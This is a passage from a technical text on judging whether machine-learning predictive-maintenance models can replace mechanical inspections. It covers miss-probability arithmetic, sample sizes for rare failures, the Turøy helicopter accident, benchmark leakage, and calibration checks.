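Treating repeat inspections as independent, however, overstates their chance of finding a crack. If a bracket hides a crack on the first visit, it will usually still hide it on the third. In the FAA trial, some cracks were much harder to find than others. Apart from the most obvious flaws and those that the job cards pointed out, the report lists 49 cracks on the aircraft that at least one inspector found. If all of them had been equally hard to see, about three would have had only one finder. In fact, 13 had only one, and five had at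 least eight. The list leaves out any crack that all twelve inspectors missed.

Suppose, then, that inspectors can never see 2 percent of the gearbox faults, and that the 90 percent applies to the rest. The miss probability becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021, or about 2.1 percent.

The model is now about 2.4 times worse than the inspections instead of fifty times. In general,

miss probability = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *d*)^*n*,

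where *b* is the share of faults that inspectors can never see, *d* is the chance of finding one of the others at a single inspection, and *n* is the number of inspections in the P-F interval. With three inspections, the results are:

| Faults that inspectors can never see | Missed if each inspection finds 90% of the rest | Missed if each inspection finds 70% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.7% |
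| 2% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |

The same model, with its 5 percent miss probability, could be fifty times worse than the inspections or somewhat better. Seventy percent is a plausible figure for a single inspection, since it was the average for the tie-clips. When the inspection is good, the result depends mostly on the share of faults that inspectors can never see, which is also the hardest figure to measure. An operator could estimate it by having a workshop take apart a sample of gearboxes soon after the mechanic has passed them.

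The calculation also assumes that every fault gives at least 600 hours of warning. A fault that led to failure in 150 hours would fall entirely between inspections 25 percent of the time. The calculation assumes a 90 percent chance of detection at every inspection, although damage normally becomes easier to see as it grows. It also assumes that the mechanic never skips an inspection and that somebody always repairs what the mechanic reports.

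The example also assumes that the third inspection leaves enough time for a repair. If faults can begin at any moment, the third inspection comes between 0 and 200 hours before the failure. If arranging a repair takes 50 hours, that inspection will be too late for a quarter of the faults, which then have only two useful inspections and a 1 percent miss probability. The average miss probability for visible faults then rises from 0.1 to about 0.33 percent. Adding the 2 percent of faults that inspectors can never see brings the total to about 2.3 percent.

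A model's hourly scores for the gearbox are even less independent than the mechanic's visits, because they all come from the same sensors and software. If the vibration sensor is too far from the bearing, the model will miss the fault in all 600 scores. A supplier therefore can't treat the scores as 600 separate chances to find the fault and multiply their small miss probabilities to get a figure near zero. The 95 percent has to be calculated per fault, and it has to include faults that the model missed because a sensor or data link was not working.

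### Measuring detection

To check the supplier's 95 percent, the operator compares the model's alerts with a list of past faults. Suppose the list has 100 faults, and the model raised an alert for 97 of them. For two of the 97, the alert came less than 50 hours before the failure, too late to arrange a repair. Those two count as misses, so the model caught 95. (A hundred faults is also a small number on which to base a safety claim.)

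The average warning time would hide late alerts. If most alerts come 400 hours ahead, the few that come 20 hours ahead are the dangerous ones, but they barely change the average. The operator should check what share of faults gave at least 50 hours of warning. It should also check that alerts persist, because an alert that clears after an hour may not lead anyone to act. Meissner and colleagues list signal stability among the standard measures of detection.

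Overall accuracy is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is developing on 10 of 10,000 flights. A model that never raises an alert is correct on 99.9 percent of the flights but misses every fault. The share of faulty flights that a model flags can also mislead, because a slow fault may last for hundreds of flights and a fast one for five. A model could flag nearly all the faulty flights and still miss every fast fault.

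The false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger an alert, and it means little unless "case" is defined. Even a rate of 0.1 percent per flight would give an airline with 300 flights a day a false alert about every three days. The share of alerts that are real also matters to the staff who respond.

Misses and false alarms depend on the same alert limit. Lowering the limit catches more faults but raises more false alarms, so both figures must come from the same setting. Otherwise a supplier could quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a cautious one. The inspection's misses and false alarms must also be measured together, since an inspector who calls everything suspicious will rarely miss a crack. One of the best performers on the FAA's test panels made 40 false calls, while another made only two.

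### Measuring remaining-life estimates

A model that estimates remaining useful life can have a different error at each stage of damage, and two measures account for this. The *prognostic horizon* is how long before failure the estimates come within a chosen margin of the true remaining life and stay there. *Alpha-lambda accuracy* measures whether the estimate at a given point in the item's life (lambda) is within a chosen percentage (alpha) of the true remaining life. Because this margin is a percentage of the remaining life, it shrinks as failure approaches.

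These invented estimates for one bearing show the difference:

| True hours left | Model's estimate | Within 50 hours? | Within 20 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 520 | No | No |
| 300 | 345 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 235 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 140 | Yes | No |
| 40 | 75 | Yes | No |

A 50-hour margin is far too wide near the end of the bearing's life, even though it gives a prognostic horizon of about 300 hours, which seems ample if a repair takes 50 hours to arrange. When the bearing has 100 hours left, the model's estimate is 140, so an operator who schedules the repair for 120 hours later will be 20 hours too late. The alpha-lambda test detects this error, and an operator can make the test stricter by allowing less error above the true value than below it.

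Predicting a failure too late is more dangerous than predicting it too early, because the part can fail in service, possibly with catastrophic results. An early prediction wastes some of the part's useful life and may disrupt the operator's schedule. Meissner and colleagues describe a measure that reflects this difference by counting early predictions as false alarms and late ones as misses.

An average error treats overestimates and underestimates of remaining life alike, which is one reason a good benchmark score is weak evidence of safety. Suppose researchers test two models on ten bearings. Model A's estimates are all 20 hours too short, so its average error is 20 hours. Model B's estimates are exact for nine bearings and 100 hours too long for the other, so its average error is 10 hours and it ranks higher. An operator that replaces each bearing 30 hours before its predicted failure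 would replace all ten in time with model A, but one would fail in service with model B.

Benchmarks for predicting remaining life also tend to consist of machines that ran to failure in a simulator or on a test rig. Every machine in such a set is on its way to failing, so the score doesn't measure false alarms on healthy equipment. In service, however, staff replace a suspect bearing before it fails, and nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. The standard measures depend on knowing the actual time to failure, so engineers can calculate them only for past failures and must assume that future failures will develop similarly.

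### Counting the harm that inspections cause

So far the comparison has included only the faults that each method misses. But mechanics can also introduce faults, as in the rotor work that led to the H160 accident. Meissner and colleagues list common errors such as leaving a panel unfastened, fitting the wrong part, overtightening a bolt and leaving a tool behind. A fair comparison also includes the errors avoided by using the model instead of the inspection.

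For each option, the operator can estimate

failures = (faults × miss probability) + (times opened × chance that opening it causes a failure).

If a fleet of the same gearboxes runs for a million hours in total and develops 20 faults, the inspections miss 2.1 percent of them, or 0.42 faults, and the model misses 5 percent, or one fault. By catching more faults, the inspections prevent 0.58 more failures than the model. But inspecting every 200 hours means opening gearboxes 5,000 times. If more than about one opening in 8,600 causes a failure, the fleet will have more failures with the inspections than with the model.

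The model also leads to some openings. If it raises 200 false alerts and a mechanic opens the gearbox each time, it avoids 4,800 openings instead of 5,000. The break-even point moves only slightly, to about one in 8,300. It would move further if mechanics responded to alerts by removing the gearbox, which gives them more chances to make a mistake than looking inside does.

It is quite possible that mechanics make a harmful error in one opening out of 8,600. Meissner and colleagues cite a method for estimating human error that gives an error rate of 0.7 to 4.5 percent for a routine, well-practised, rapid task. At those rates, mechanics would make between 35 and 225 errors in 5,000 inspections, most of them harmless or noticed in time. At the lowest error rate, the inspections would be worse than the model if more than one in 60 errors caused a failure, and at the highest, if more than one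 in 390 did. But these rates are for a general type of task and not for this gearbox, so they can't establish whether the inspections are worse.

An operator can check its own records for evidence that opening the gearbox causes failures. If it does, failures should be more frequent in the first 50 hours after an inspection than in the remaining 150. Some maintenance errors take much longer to show up, though, so not finding this pattern doesn't prove that the inspections are harmless. The operator should also compare failures of similar severity, so that a slow oil leak from a badly fitted cover doesn't count as much as a seized gearbox.

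The argument from harm is strongest for very rare faults. If 2 faults developed in a million hours instead of 20, the inspections would prevent 0.058 more failures than the model, and one harmful error in about 86,000 openings would cancel that benefit.

Even if the harm is real, the operator could address it without a model. It could fit an inspection window so that nobody has to open the gearbox. It could also lengthen the interval to just under 300 hours, which still guarantees two inspections within the 600-hour warning period. The mechanic would then open the gearbox about a third less often, and the miss probability would rise from 2.1 to about 3 percent, still below the model's 5 percent.

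## Testing the model on failures that almost never happen

A supplier who says a model catches 95 percent of gearbox faults needs a list of past faults to prove it. That list is usually very short for the failures that matter most to safety.

### Why there is so little failure data

Designers try to make dangerous failures rare, and maintenance makes them rarer still. If a bearing failure could bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer makes the bearing stronger than it needs to be, and the airline replaces it at the first sign of damage. A fleet may fly for decades with only a handful of such failures. An analyst planning maintenance for a critical failure would like a record of many such failures, but an operator with that record would already have had many accidents. RCM writers call this the Resnikoff conundrum, after Howard Resnikoff, a mathematician who worked on RCM in the 1970s.

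Preventive maintenance also cuts short the operating histories that do exist. When a mechanic replaces a working bearing at 800 hours, engineers learn only that it lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such a history *censored*.

Detection can be tested on developing failures, which are more common than accidents. If a workshop finds that a removed bearing had begun to flake, engineers can check whether the model had already raised an alert.

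### How many failures a test needs

If a model misses each failure with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of catching all *n* failures in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5 percent, the model has a 60 percent chance of catching all of 10 failures, but only a 4.8 percent chance of catching all of 59. A model with a miss probability of 5 percent or more would therefore catch all 59 in fewer than one in 20 tests. If a model does catch all 59, engineers say the test has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its miss probability is below 5 percent.

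To find the number of failures for any other target, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Miss probability to rule out | Failures needed, with no misses | Time needed at four failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 15 years |
| 1% or more | 299 | 75 years |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 749 years |

When *p* is small, dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer. Three independent inspections that each find 90 percent of faults have a combined miss probability of 0.1 percent, so an operator would need almost 3,000 failures to prove that a model was at least that good.

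These are the smallest possible tests. If the model misses one failure, the operator needs 93 failures instead of 59 to reach the same conclusion. A model that misses 2 percent of failures is well within the 5 percent target, but it has only a 30 percent chance of catching all 59.

By the same reasoning, a model that catches all *n* failures in a test could still have a miss probability as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26 percent for ten failures. A supplier whose model caught 95 of 100 faults can only rule out miss probabilities above about 10 percent.

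The calculation also assumes that future failures will be like the ones in the test. Suppose a model catches all 59 failures of a gearbox, of which 55 were flaking bearings and four were cracked gears. This is good evidence that the model catches flaking bearings, but with only four cracked gears in the test, its probability of missing one could still be as high as 53 percent. If cracked gears are the dangerous failure mode, the operator has to count them separately.

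Finally, engineers have to settle on the model and its alert limit before the test. If they lower the limit after a miss and test on the same 59 failures again, a perfect score shows only that the new limit works for those failures.

### The helicopter accident near Turøy

On 29 April 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP helicopter was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen. It was flying level at 2,000 feet near the Norwegian island of Turøy when its main rotor came off, killing all 13 people on board. The crew had received no warning, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018).

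The main gearbox, which drives the rotor, contained a set of eight planet gears that circled a central gear. Each planet gear turned on rollers that ran along its inner surface, so it was also the outer ring of a bearing. One of the eight broke from metal fatigue. The crack started at a microscopic pit in the bearing surface, probably after trapped debris had scratched a roller. It then grew beneath the surface, turned towards the gear teeth and split the rim. The broken gear jammed the others, and the gearbox burst.

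Airbus had taken this part of the gearbox apart 260 flight hours earlier, after the gearbox fell off a truck, and its records show no damage to the planet gears. The crack must therefore have developed within those 260 hours. The investigators found no physical evidence linking the crack to the fall and could not establish how quickly it had grown.

The helicopter had two kinds of monitoring, both of them conventional. Neither used machine learning.

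Magnetic chip detectors collected metal from the gearbox oil. The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing would always shed flakes well before the gear broke. Particles that bridged a detector's 2.28-millimetre gap would set off a cockpit warning. Mechanics also checked the detectors every 50 flight hours. They had checked them six times since installing the gearbox, most recently about 15 hours before the accident, and had found no metal.

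The gear had shed about 28 square millimetres of its surface before it broke, but a rig test showed that the detectors caught only 12 percent of the metal released in this part of the gearbox. At that rate, they would have caught about 3.4 square millimetres. The maintenance rules called for removing the gearbox when mechanics collected 50 square millimetres of particles in total, or a single particle above a certain size. A gear that shed only small flakes would have had to lose more than 400 square millimetres to reach that total. Investigators also discovered that the oil cooler trapped particles on their way to the filter, where mechanics might otherwise have found them.

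The second system measured vibration. Its recordings showed no abnormal trend, even when investigators reviewed them again knowing what had happened. The investigators concluded that the system could not detect fatigue fractures in these planet gears.

The helicopter met the certification rules of its time. Those rules required chip detectors but did not specify how much metal the detectors had to catch, so nobody had to measure how much they caught.

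The board made twelve recommendations. It asked EASA to set performance requirements for chip detectors and to support research into how such cracks grow and how to detect damage in planet gear bearings. It wanted manufacturers to examine the critical parts that workshops reject and to check their design assumptions throughout a part's life. It also called for guidance on the different ways components degrade, procedures for critical parts after an unusual event such as a fall, and reliability rules for offshore helicopters. Two recommendations concerned investigators' access to documents. In the remaining two, which did not depend on detection, the board asked EASA to require gearboxes in which no internal failure could be catastrophic, and Airbus to improve the design of this one.

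EASA grounded the helicopters about a month after the accident and let them fly again in October 2016, but Norway and the United Kingdom kept their own bans until July 2017. Airbus withdrew the planet gears made with one supplier's bearings, shortened the service life of the others, and introduced a magnetic plug that catches about 50 percent of the metal. Mechanics had to check for metal every 10 hours. Airbus estimated that, with these measures, flaking on a gear's outer ring had a more than 95 percent chance of being detected before the gear failed. Showing this from field cases alone would take 59 flaking rings, all detected before failure, but the two helicopter types with this design had only eight recorded cases of flaking between 2001 and 2016.

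The board objected that a better plug could not guarantee a warning if the gear released too little metal. A similar accident had happened off Scotland in 2009, and the board thought the response had been inadequate. In *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, its reply to the report, EASA urged readers to judge those earlier actions by what people knew at the time. In 2019 Airbus said it was confident it had found the root cause of the Norwegian crash (Perry, 2019, *Airbus Helicopters finds root cause of Turoy H225 crash*).

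No machine learning was involved, but a model using the same sensors could not have recovered a signal that they never picked up. Its training data would also have been misleading. Between 2001 and 2016, the two helicopter types had 29 recorded cases of flaking in these bearings, counting both the inner and outer rings, and no known case in which a planet gear broke without shedding metal first. A model could have detected all 29 cases and still missed a crack that produces little flaking.

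The airline kept the mechanic's inspection, but that did not help either. The mechanic and the cockpit warning both relied on metal reaching the same detectors, so both would miss a failure if the metal didn't get there.

### Removed parts

Because field failures are so scarce, engineers look for other evidence, and the best source is often parts that workshops reject, since they have real damage from normal use. Fewer than 10 percent of the planet gears in these helicopters reached their time limit. Workshops rejected the rest earlier, mostly for dents, corrosion or pitting. But Accident Investigation Board Norway found that Airbus did not cut open any of the scrapped gears between the 2009 and 2016 accidents. Some may have contained the same kind of hidden crack. When Airbus examined nearly 500 used gears after the 2016 accident, it found dents or microscopic pits on almost all of them.

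To measure how many faults a model misses, a workshop has to take apart some of the components the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 30 gearboxes in a fleet, all of them damaged, and leaves 1,000 unflagged. The workshop opens 200 of the unflagged ones, chosen at random, and finds damage in three. That suggests about 15 damaged gearboxes among the 1,000, so the model missed an estimated 15 of 45 faults, or 33 percent. Counting only the three faults found would put the miss rate at 3 of 33, or 9 percent, which is too low because it ignores the 800 unflagged gearboxes that were not opened.

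Dismantling a part shows how badly it was damaged that day but not how much longer it would have lasted, so it is better evidence of whether the model can detect damage than of how far ahead it can warn of failure.

### Seeded faults on test rigs

Engineers can also create failures on purpose. They cut a notch in a gear tooth or a pit in a bearing, mount the part on a rig and run it, until it breaks if necessary. With these *seeded faults*, they know exactly what was wrong and when, and nobody gets hurt if the monitoring misses them.

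A machined notch may not behave like natural damage, however, because it has a different shape and skips the early stage in which a fatigue crack forms. A rig may also lack the noise and changing loads of a working machine. Above all, engineers can seed only the faults they have thought of.

Airbus did have some evidence from rig tests that its chip detectors worked. During fatigue tests of gear teeth for the helicopter's certification, flaking occurred twice and the detectors caught it both times. Airbus took this as confirmation that the system worked on ordinary flaking, but the investigators judged the evidence inadequate. Detecting two cases out of two is compatible with a miss probability as high as 78 percent. The 12 percent figure came from a later rig programme, which Airbus started after the 2009 accident to study how the gear had failed. Nobody fully examined that programme's findings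 about the detectors until after the 2016 accident.

### Pooled fleets

Ten operators with four failures a year each would need about a year and a half to collect 59 failures by pooling their data, while one operator alone would need 15 years. Pooling works only if their machines fail in the same way and give the same warning.

Airbus's safety case for returning the helicopters to service shows how much the choice of fleet can matter. Using experience from three helicopter types, Airbus estimated the probability of a planet gear failing from fatigue without being detected first at 4.3 in a billion per flight hour. One of the types, the AS 332 L1, had a different gearbox with nine planet gears. Its inner bearing rings were more heavily loaded and flaked more often, so the flaking may well have given a warning before the outer ring, which is part of the gear, was in danger. Without that type,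 the estimate rises to 28 in a billion, about six and a half times as high.

Even helicopters of the same type could have different planet gear bearings. Two suppliers made the bearings to the same specification, but one supplier's design put more stress on the outer ring. The gears that broke in 2009 and 2016 both had that supplier's bearings. Airbus had not compared the two designs' service records, and the difference became fully clear only after the second accident. Before pooling data, an operator should at least check part numbers, suppliers and operating conditions, and calculate the miss probability with and without each group.

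### Physics-based models

A physics-based model calculates how damage grows from the loads on a part and the properties of its material, so it needs fewer examples of failure. For a growing fatigue crack, engineers often use the Paris law:

growth per load cycle = *C* × (Δ*K*)^*m*.

Here Δ*K* measures how much the stress around the crack tip changes during each cycle. Laboratories find the constants *C* and *m* by growing cracks in test pieces. For many steels *m* is about 3, so a 10 percent increase in Δ*K* makes the crack grow about 33 percent faster (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

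Such a model can make reasonable predictions for loads that no machine in the fleet has experienced, where relying on a model trained only on past data is risky. But it works only for a mechanism that engineers understand. At Turøy, engineers had wrongly assumed that the crack would turn back to the surface and release metal, and the investigators still could not fully explain why it had grown inwards. A physics-based model built on that assumption would have predicted plenty of debris.

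### Leakage between training and test data

Published results for machine learning models often look far better than the previous examples suggest. Scores near 100 percent are common in research on bearing faults, often because of *leakage*, meaning that the test data contain clues the model could have learned in training but would not have in service.

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training a neural network once and changing only the test recordings. They used vibration data from three universities. They scored the model by the chance that it ranks a random recording with a given fault above a random one without it, so guessing scores 50 percent.

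| Recordings in the test | Case Western Reserve | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bearings that the model had never seen | 63% | 54% | 87% |
| Includes other recordings of the training bearings | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Later parts of the training recordings themselves | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, which depends on small details of its shape and mounting. A model can learn to recognise an individual bearing from this pattern and associate it with a fault. The model then gets an excellent score when tested on the same bearing at a different speed or load, but what it has learned doesn't help it detect faults in a replacement bearing.

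The problem is widespread. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight had divided their recordings at random, nine had divided them by operating condition, such as load or speed, and one did not explain its method. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores of 97 percent or more.

Leakage can also lead an operator to choose the wrong model. In separate tests with unseen bearings from the Case Western data, a simpler method using measurements chosen by engineers scored 85 percent, while the best neural network scored 75 percent. Scores also rose when the researchers spread the same amount of training data over more bearings.

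An accurate average can still conceal poor performance on one kind of fault. On unseen bearings from Ottawa, the best model scored 93 percent overall. With its limits set to catch 90 percent of faults, it raised false alarms on 7 to 9 percent of recordings for three kinds of fault, but on 46 percent for the fourth, damage to the cage that holds the rolling elements apart.

An operator can prevent this kind of leakage by keeping all the data from each bearing in either the training set or the test set. If the records do not identify individual bearings, Vieira and colleagues suggest dividing the data by sensor or, better, by groups of neighbouring sensors.

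The order of events also matters, because a model in service never has data from the future. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026) describes a test on equipment from Nokia in which all the training data predated the test data. That prevents leakage from future data, but a machine that runs through both periods could still cause leakage by appearing in both sets, so a careful test separates the data by machine and by date.

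The Nokia data include 297,345 labelled hourly samples for one device. Such totals are a poor measure of a test's strength, because a machine that runs for a year and then fails produces 8,760 hourly samples but counts as only one failure in the sample-size formula.

### Simulated engines

A simulator can produce 3,000 failures without damaging anything. The best-known simulated failures come from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of a large turbofan engine. Its standard data sets cover about 1,400 engines, with readings from 21 sensors (Ma, Flanigan and Bergés, 2026, *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance*). Each set includes one or two kinds of fault.

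C-MAPSS records a single snapshot of sensor readings for each flight. Its successor, N-CMAPSS, simulates whole flights from climb to descent, using flight profiles recorded on real aircraft. It has fewer engines but more kinds of fault.

The successor, N-CMAPSS, is more realistic but leaves out much of what happens to a working engine. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, point out that every engine in it runs to failure, with at least one deteriorating component and damage that never stabilises. Real fleets consist mostly of engines that have not failed. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) adds that the simulated engines wear unusually fast and never receive maintenance. A newer data set, made for a 2025 competition, simulates maintenance but has only a handful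 of examples.

Many studies use only a small part of the data. In *CruiseBench*, Cheng and Miao (2026) compared the methods of fifteen earlier N-CMAPSS studies. Eight of them used a single subset, DS02, which contains nine engines. The standard split leaves three of those engines for testing, and a model that caught all three failures could still have a 63 percent chance of missing any given failure.

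The scores are also hard to compare. Cheng and Miao report an average error of 3.5 flights for their best model, while Henry and colleagues report 11.5 on much the same engines. Researchers usually cap the remaining life. With a cap of 40, an engine with 70 flights left counts as having 40. A low cap makes large errors impossible. Cheng and Miao used caps of 28 to 43 flights, and they warn against ranking results obtained under different rules.

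Simulation is still useful for rejecting poor models and finding the conditions in which a model makes mistakes. But if a model predicted all 3,000 simulated failures, that would establish a low miss probability only for failures in the simulator. The operator would need other evidence that real engines fail in the same way.

### Failure modes and machines the model has not seen

Researchers can test a model on an unfamiliar kind of failure by leaving that kind out of its training data. Henry and colleagues did this with 99 simulated engines from the N-CMAPSS dataset. Their model estimates an engine's remaining life using 411 if-then rules and average readings from 13 sensors during cruise. The data came in nine files, most of them with a different combination of failing components. They held out each file in turn, training the model on the other eight and testing it on the one held out.

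For eight of the nine files, the typical error was between 10 and 13 flights, about the same as when the model was trained on every kind of failure. For the ninth, which covered engines whose only fault was in the fan, the error was nearly 20 flights. It was also in the dangerous direction, since the estimates stayed close to their maximum as the engines approached failure.

The problem came from the sensors. The researchers tried all 286 possible groups of three and found none that could reliably isolate the fan's condition during cruise. They could have discovered this by asking which measurement changes when the fan deteriorates, without testing on a new failure. The average error over all nine files was 12.2 flights, which gives little sign of the problem.

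Even this test was easier than predicting an entirely new kind of failure. When the researchers withheld the file with fan faults, the training data still included fan damage, but only in engines where all five main components deteriorated together.

Moving a model to another machine can be harder still. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, combined vibration data with written descriptions of each machine and its operating conditions. They tested their model on ten public sets of bearing data:

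| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All ten data sets mixed together | 99.4% |
| New speeds and loads between those in training | Above 80% in most cases |
| A new machine, with no examples from it | 20.3% |
| The same machine, after five labelled examples of each condition | 95.6% |

The last row shows a large recovery, which could save a factory a lot of work on common faults. It is less helpful for a dangerous failure that the machine's owner has never experienced, because the owner would not have five examples to provide. An operator would also want to know whether the five examples came from the same bearings as the test recordings, since this overlap would again let the model recognise individual bearings.

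Ma and colleagues tested five general-purpose models that had learned from huge collections of unrelated time series, training only a small final layer of each on C-MAPSS engines. When all the engines flew under one operating condition, one of the five, TimesFM, had a typical error of 18 flights, compared with 12 to 21 for models built specifically for the task. With six operating conditions, TimesFM's error rose to 52 flights. Moirai did best of the five, with an error of 37, but the best specialised model had an error of 16. Remaining life in these data never exceeds 125 flights, so an error of 37 or more makes an estimate nearly useless for planning a repair.

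Moirai did better than the other four models because it processes data from all the sensors together. This helps it distinguish a temperature rise caused by damage from one caused by a change in how the aircraft is flying. When Ma and colleagues also specified which sensors belong to which part of the engine, the results came close to those of the specialised models and sometimes beat them. A newer version of one of the five models appeared after their experiments and may do better.

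*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) recommends that research institutions and manufacturers build large shared data sets to train general prediction models. Sharing data would probably improve predictions of common failures, but it would help less with the rarest ones because there may be no examples to share.

### Novelty detection

A fault classifier normally has to choose one of the conditions it learned in training. *Novelty detection* lets it report that the data match none of them. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines the task for a model trained to recognise healthy equipment and several faults. The test data also contain faults missing from its training, which the model must reject as unknown while still correctly classifying the conditions it learned.

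One common method turns each stretch of sensor data into a set of features. Data from healthy machines form one cluster, and data from each known fault form their own. The model measures how far a new reading lies from the nearest cluster and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a limit. A mechanic can then check a machine that an ordinary classifier would have labelled healthy.

The limit is hard to set. If 1 percent of healthy readings fall outside it, a model that checks a machine every hour will raise about 88 false alerts a year. Engineers can require several unusual readings in a row, which reduces false alerts but shortens the warning.

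New operating conditions can also look like new faults. In the open-set task, the training and test data cover the same operating modes, so only the faults are new. In a real plant, a new product or an unusually hot summer may produce readings nobody has recorded before. If staff find nothing wrong after several such alerts, they may raise the limit and make a real fault easier to miss.

A more serious weakness is that novelty detection can miss an unknown fault. The fault's readings can fall within the cluster of a known and harmless fault, or within the healthy cluster, for example when the sensors don't respond to the damage. The fan fault in the simulated engines hardly showed in the cruise data, and the crack at Turøy produced no abnormal trend in the vibration data.

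It is also very hard to measure how well novelty detection works. Engineers can withhold each known fault in turn and see whether the model rejects it. If it rejects five out of five, the sample-size formula suggests a miss probability of at most 45 percent. The true probability could be higher, because the formula assumes that the known faults are a random sample of all possible faults, and they are not. People tend to discover the faults that leave clear signs first, and they choose sensors to detect them. An operator can use novelty detection to decide where to add inspections, but cannot rely on a good test score to drop an inspection that might find something nobody has thought of.

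## Checking calibration and detecting drift in service

A model can pass its tests and still give misleading probabilities, and even one that works well at first can get worse as sensors, equipment and working conditions change. Suppose a chemical plant inspects a gearbox only when the model puts the gearbox's risk of failing in the next month above 1 in 1,000. If the model's probabilities are ten times too low, the plant is accepting a risk of up to 1 in 100.

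The same model may still rank damaged gearboxes above sound ones. The plant could then set an alert limit from the scores that gearboxes reached before past failures, without treating the scores as probabilities. To compare the risk with a safety target or add up the risks of a whole fleet, the plant needs a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

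### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, engineers group similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of machines that failed. These invented results are for 1,000 gearboxes that ran for a year without anyone acting on the predictions:

| Gearboxes | Predicted risk | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 16 | 24 | 3% |
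| 120 | 20% | 24 | 24 | 20% |
| 80 | 60% | 48 | 32 | 40% |

A *reliability diagram* plots the predicted risk along the bottom and the share that failed up the side, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the safest gearboxes lies slightly above the diagonal and the point for the riskiest lies well below it, which means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the same pattern in medical models, as well as the opposite one, in which predictions stay too close to the average. Comparing only the totals, 88 predicted failures and 80 actual ones, would hide most of the problem.

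The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps between prediction and outcome, weighting each group by its size. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.08 × 20, or 2.4 percentage points. The result depends on the grouping, and would be only 0.8 points with all 1,000 gearboxes in one group. For models that name a fault, *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) uses a version that compares the model's confidence in its diagnoses with how often they are right.

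The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, so lower is better. The gearbox model scores 0.065, while predicting 8 percent for every gearbox would score 0.074. Correcting the three predictions to 3, 20 and 40 percent would lower the score to 0.062. Separating good gearboxes from bad ones also lowers the score, so a low score doesn't prove that the probabilities are right.

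Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, according to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026). A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose that number using data the network did not train on. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on a network that tells vehicles from animals in photographs, and it lowered a score of 99 percent to a probability of about 66 percent. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports only a small gain for a model of vehicle maintenance needs, with the Brier score falling from 0.082 to 0.080.

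### Very small probabilities

These measures are poor at revealing errors in the small risks that matter most to safety. Suppose a model gives every gearbox a yearly risk of 0.1 percent when the true risk is 1 percent, ten times higher. Its expected calibration error is 0.9 percentage points, which looks better than the 2.4 points in the example above. Its Brier score is 0.00998, only slightly worse than the 0.00990 that the correct probability would score.

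Comparing the number of failures predicted with the number observed is more informative, but it takes a large fleet. With 2,000 gearboxes and a predicted annual risk of 1 in 1,000, the operator expects two failures a year. If the true risk were 1 in 100, about 20 would fail and the error would be obvious. If it were 2 in 1,000, the operator would still have a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer failures in a year. An operator with 50 gearboxes would expect one failure in 20 years and could not check the prediction this way.

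### Intervals for remaining life

A model that estimates a bearing's remaining life can give an interval, such as 140 to 260 hours, instead of a single figure. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true remaining life, and for 95 percent intervals it should be 95 percent. Intervals can have high coverage but be too wide to be useful, so the width matters as well. The operator should also count separately the bearings that fail before their interval starts (140 hours in this example), because late predictions are the dangerous ones.

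*Conformal prediction* sets the width of the interval from the model's past errors. Suppose engineers have 99 bearings that ran to failure and that the model did not train on. They calculate one error for each bearing and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 60 hours, they extend each new estimate by 60 hours in both directions, so an estimate of 200 hours becomes 140 to 260. If a new bearing is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 95.

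Conformal prediction works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022) confirmed that it works on NASA's simulated turbofan engines. But calibrating a 95 percent interval takes at least 19 failures, and a 99.9 percent interval takes at least 999. The coverage guarantee is also an average over all bearings, so coverage may be lower for those close to failure.

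Leakage, where readings from the same engine appear in both the training and calibration data, can make prediction intervals too narrow. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests this with 95 percent intervals for simulated engines. A simple conformal method calibrated on engines the model had not seen covered 96 percent of cases on new engines, and 90 percent in the worst band of remaining life. With leakage, coverage fell to 90 percent overall and 78 percent in the worst band.

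### Coverage under changed conditions

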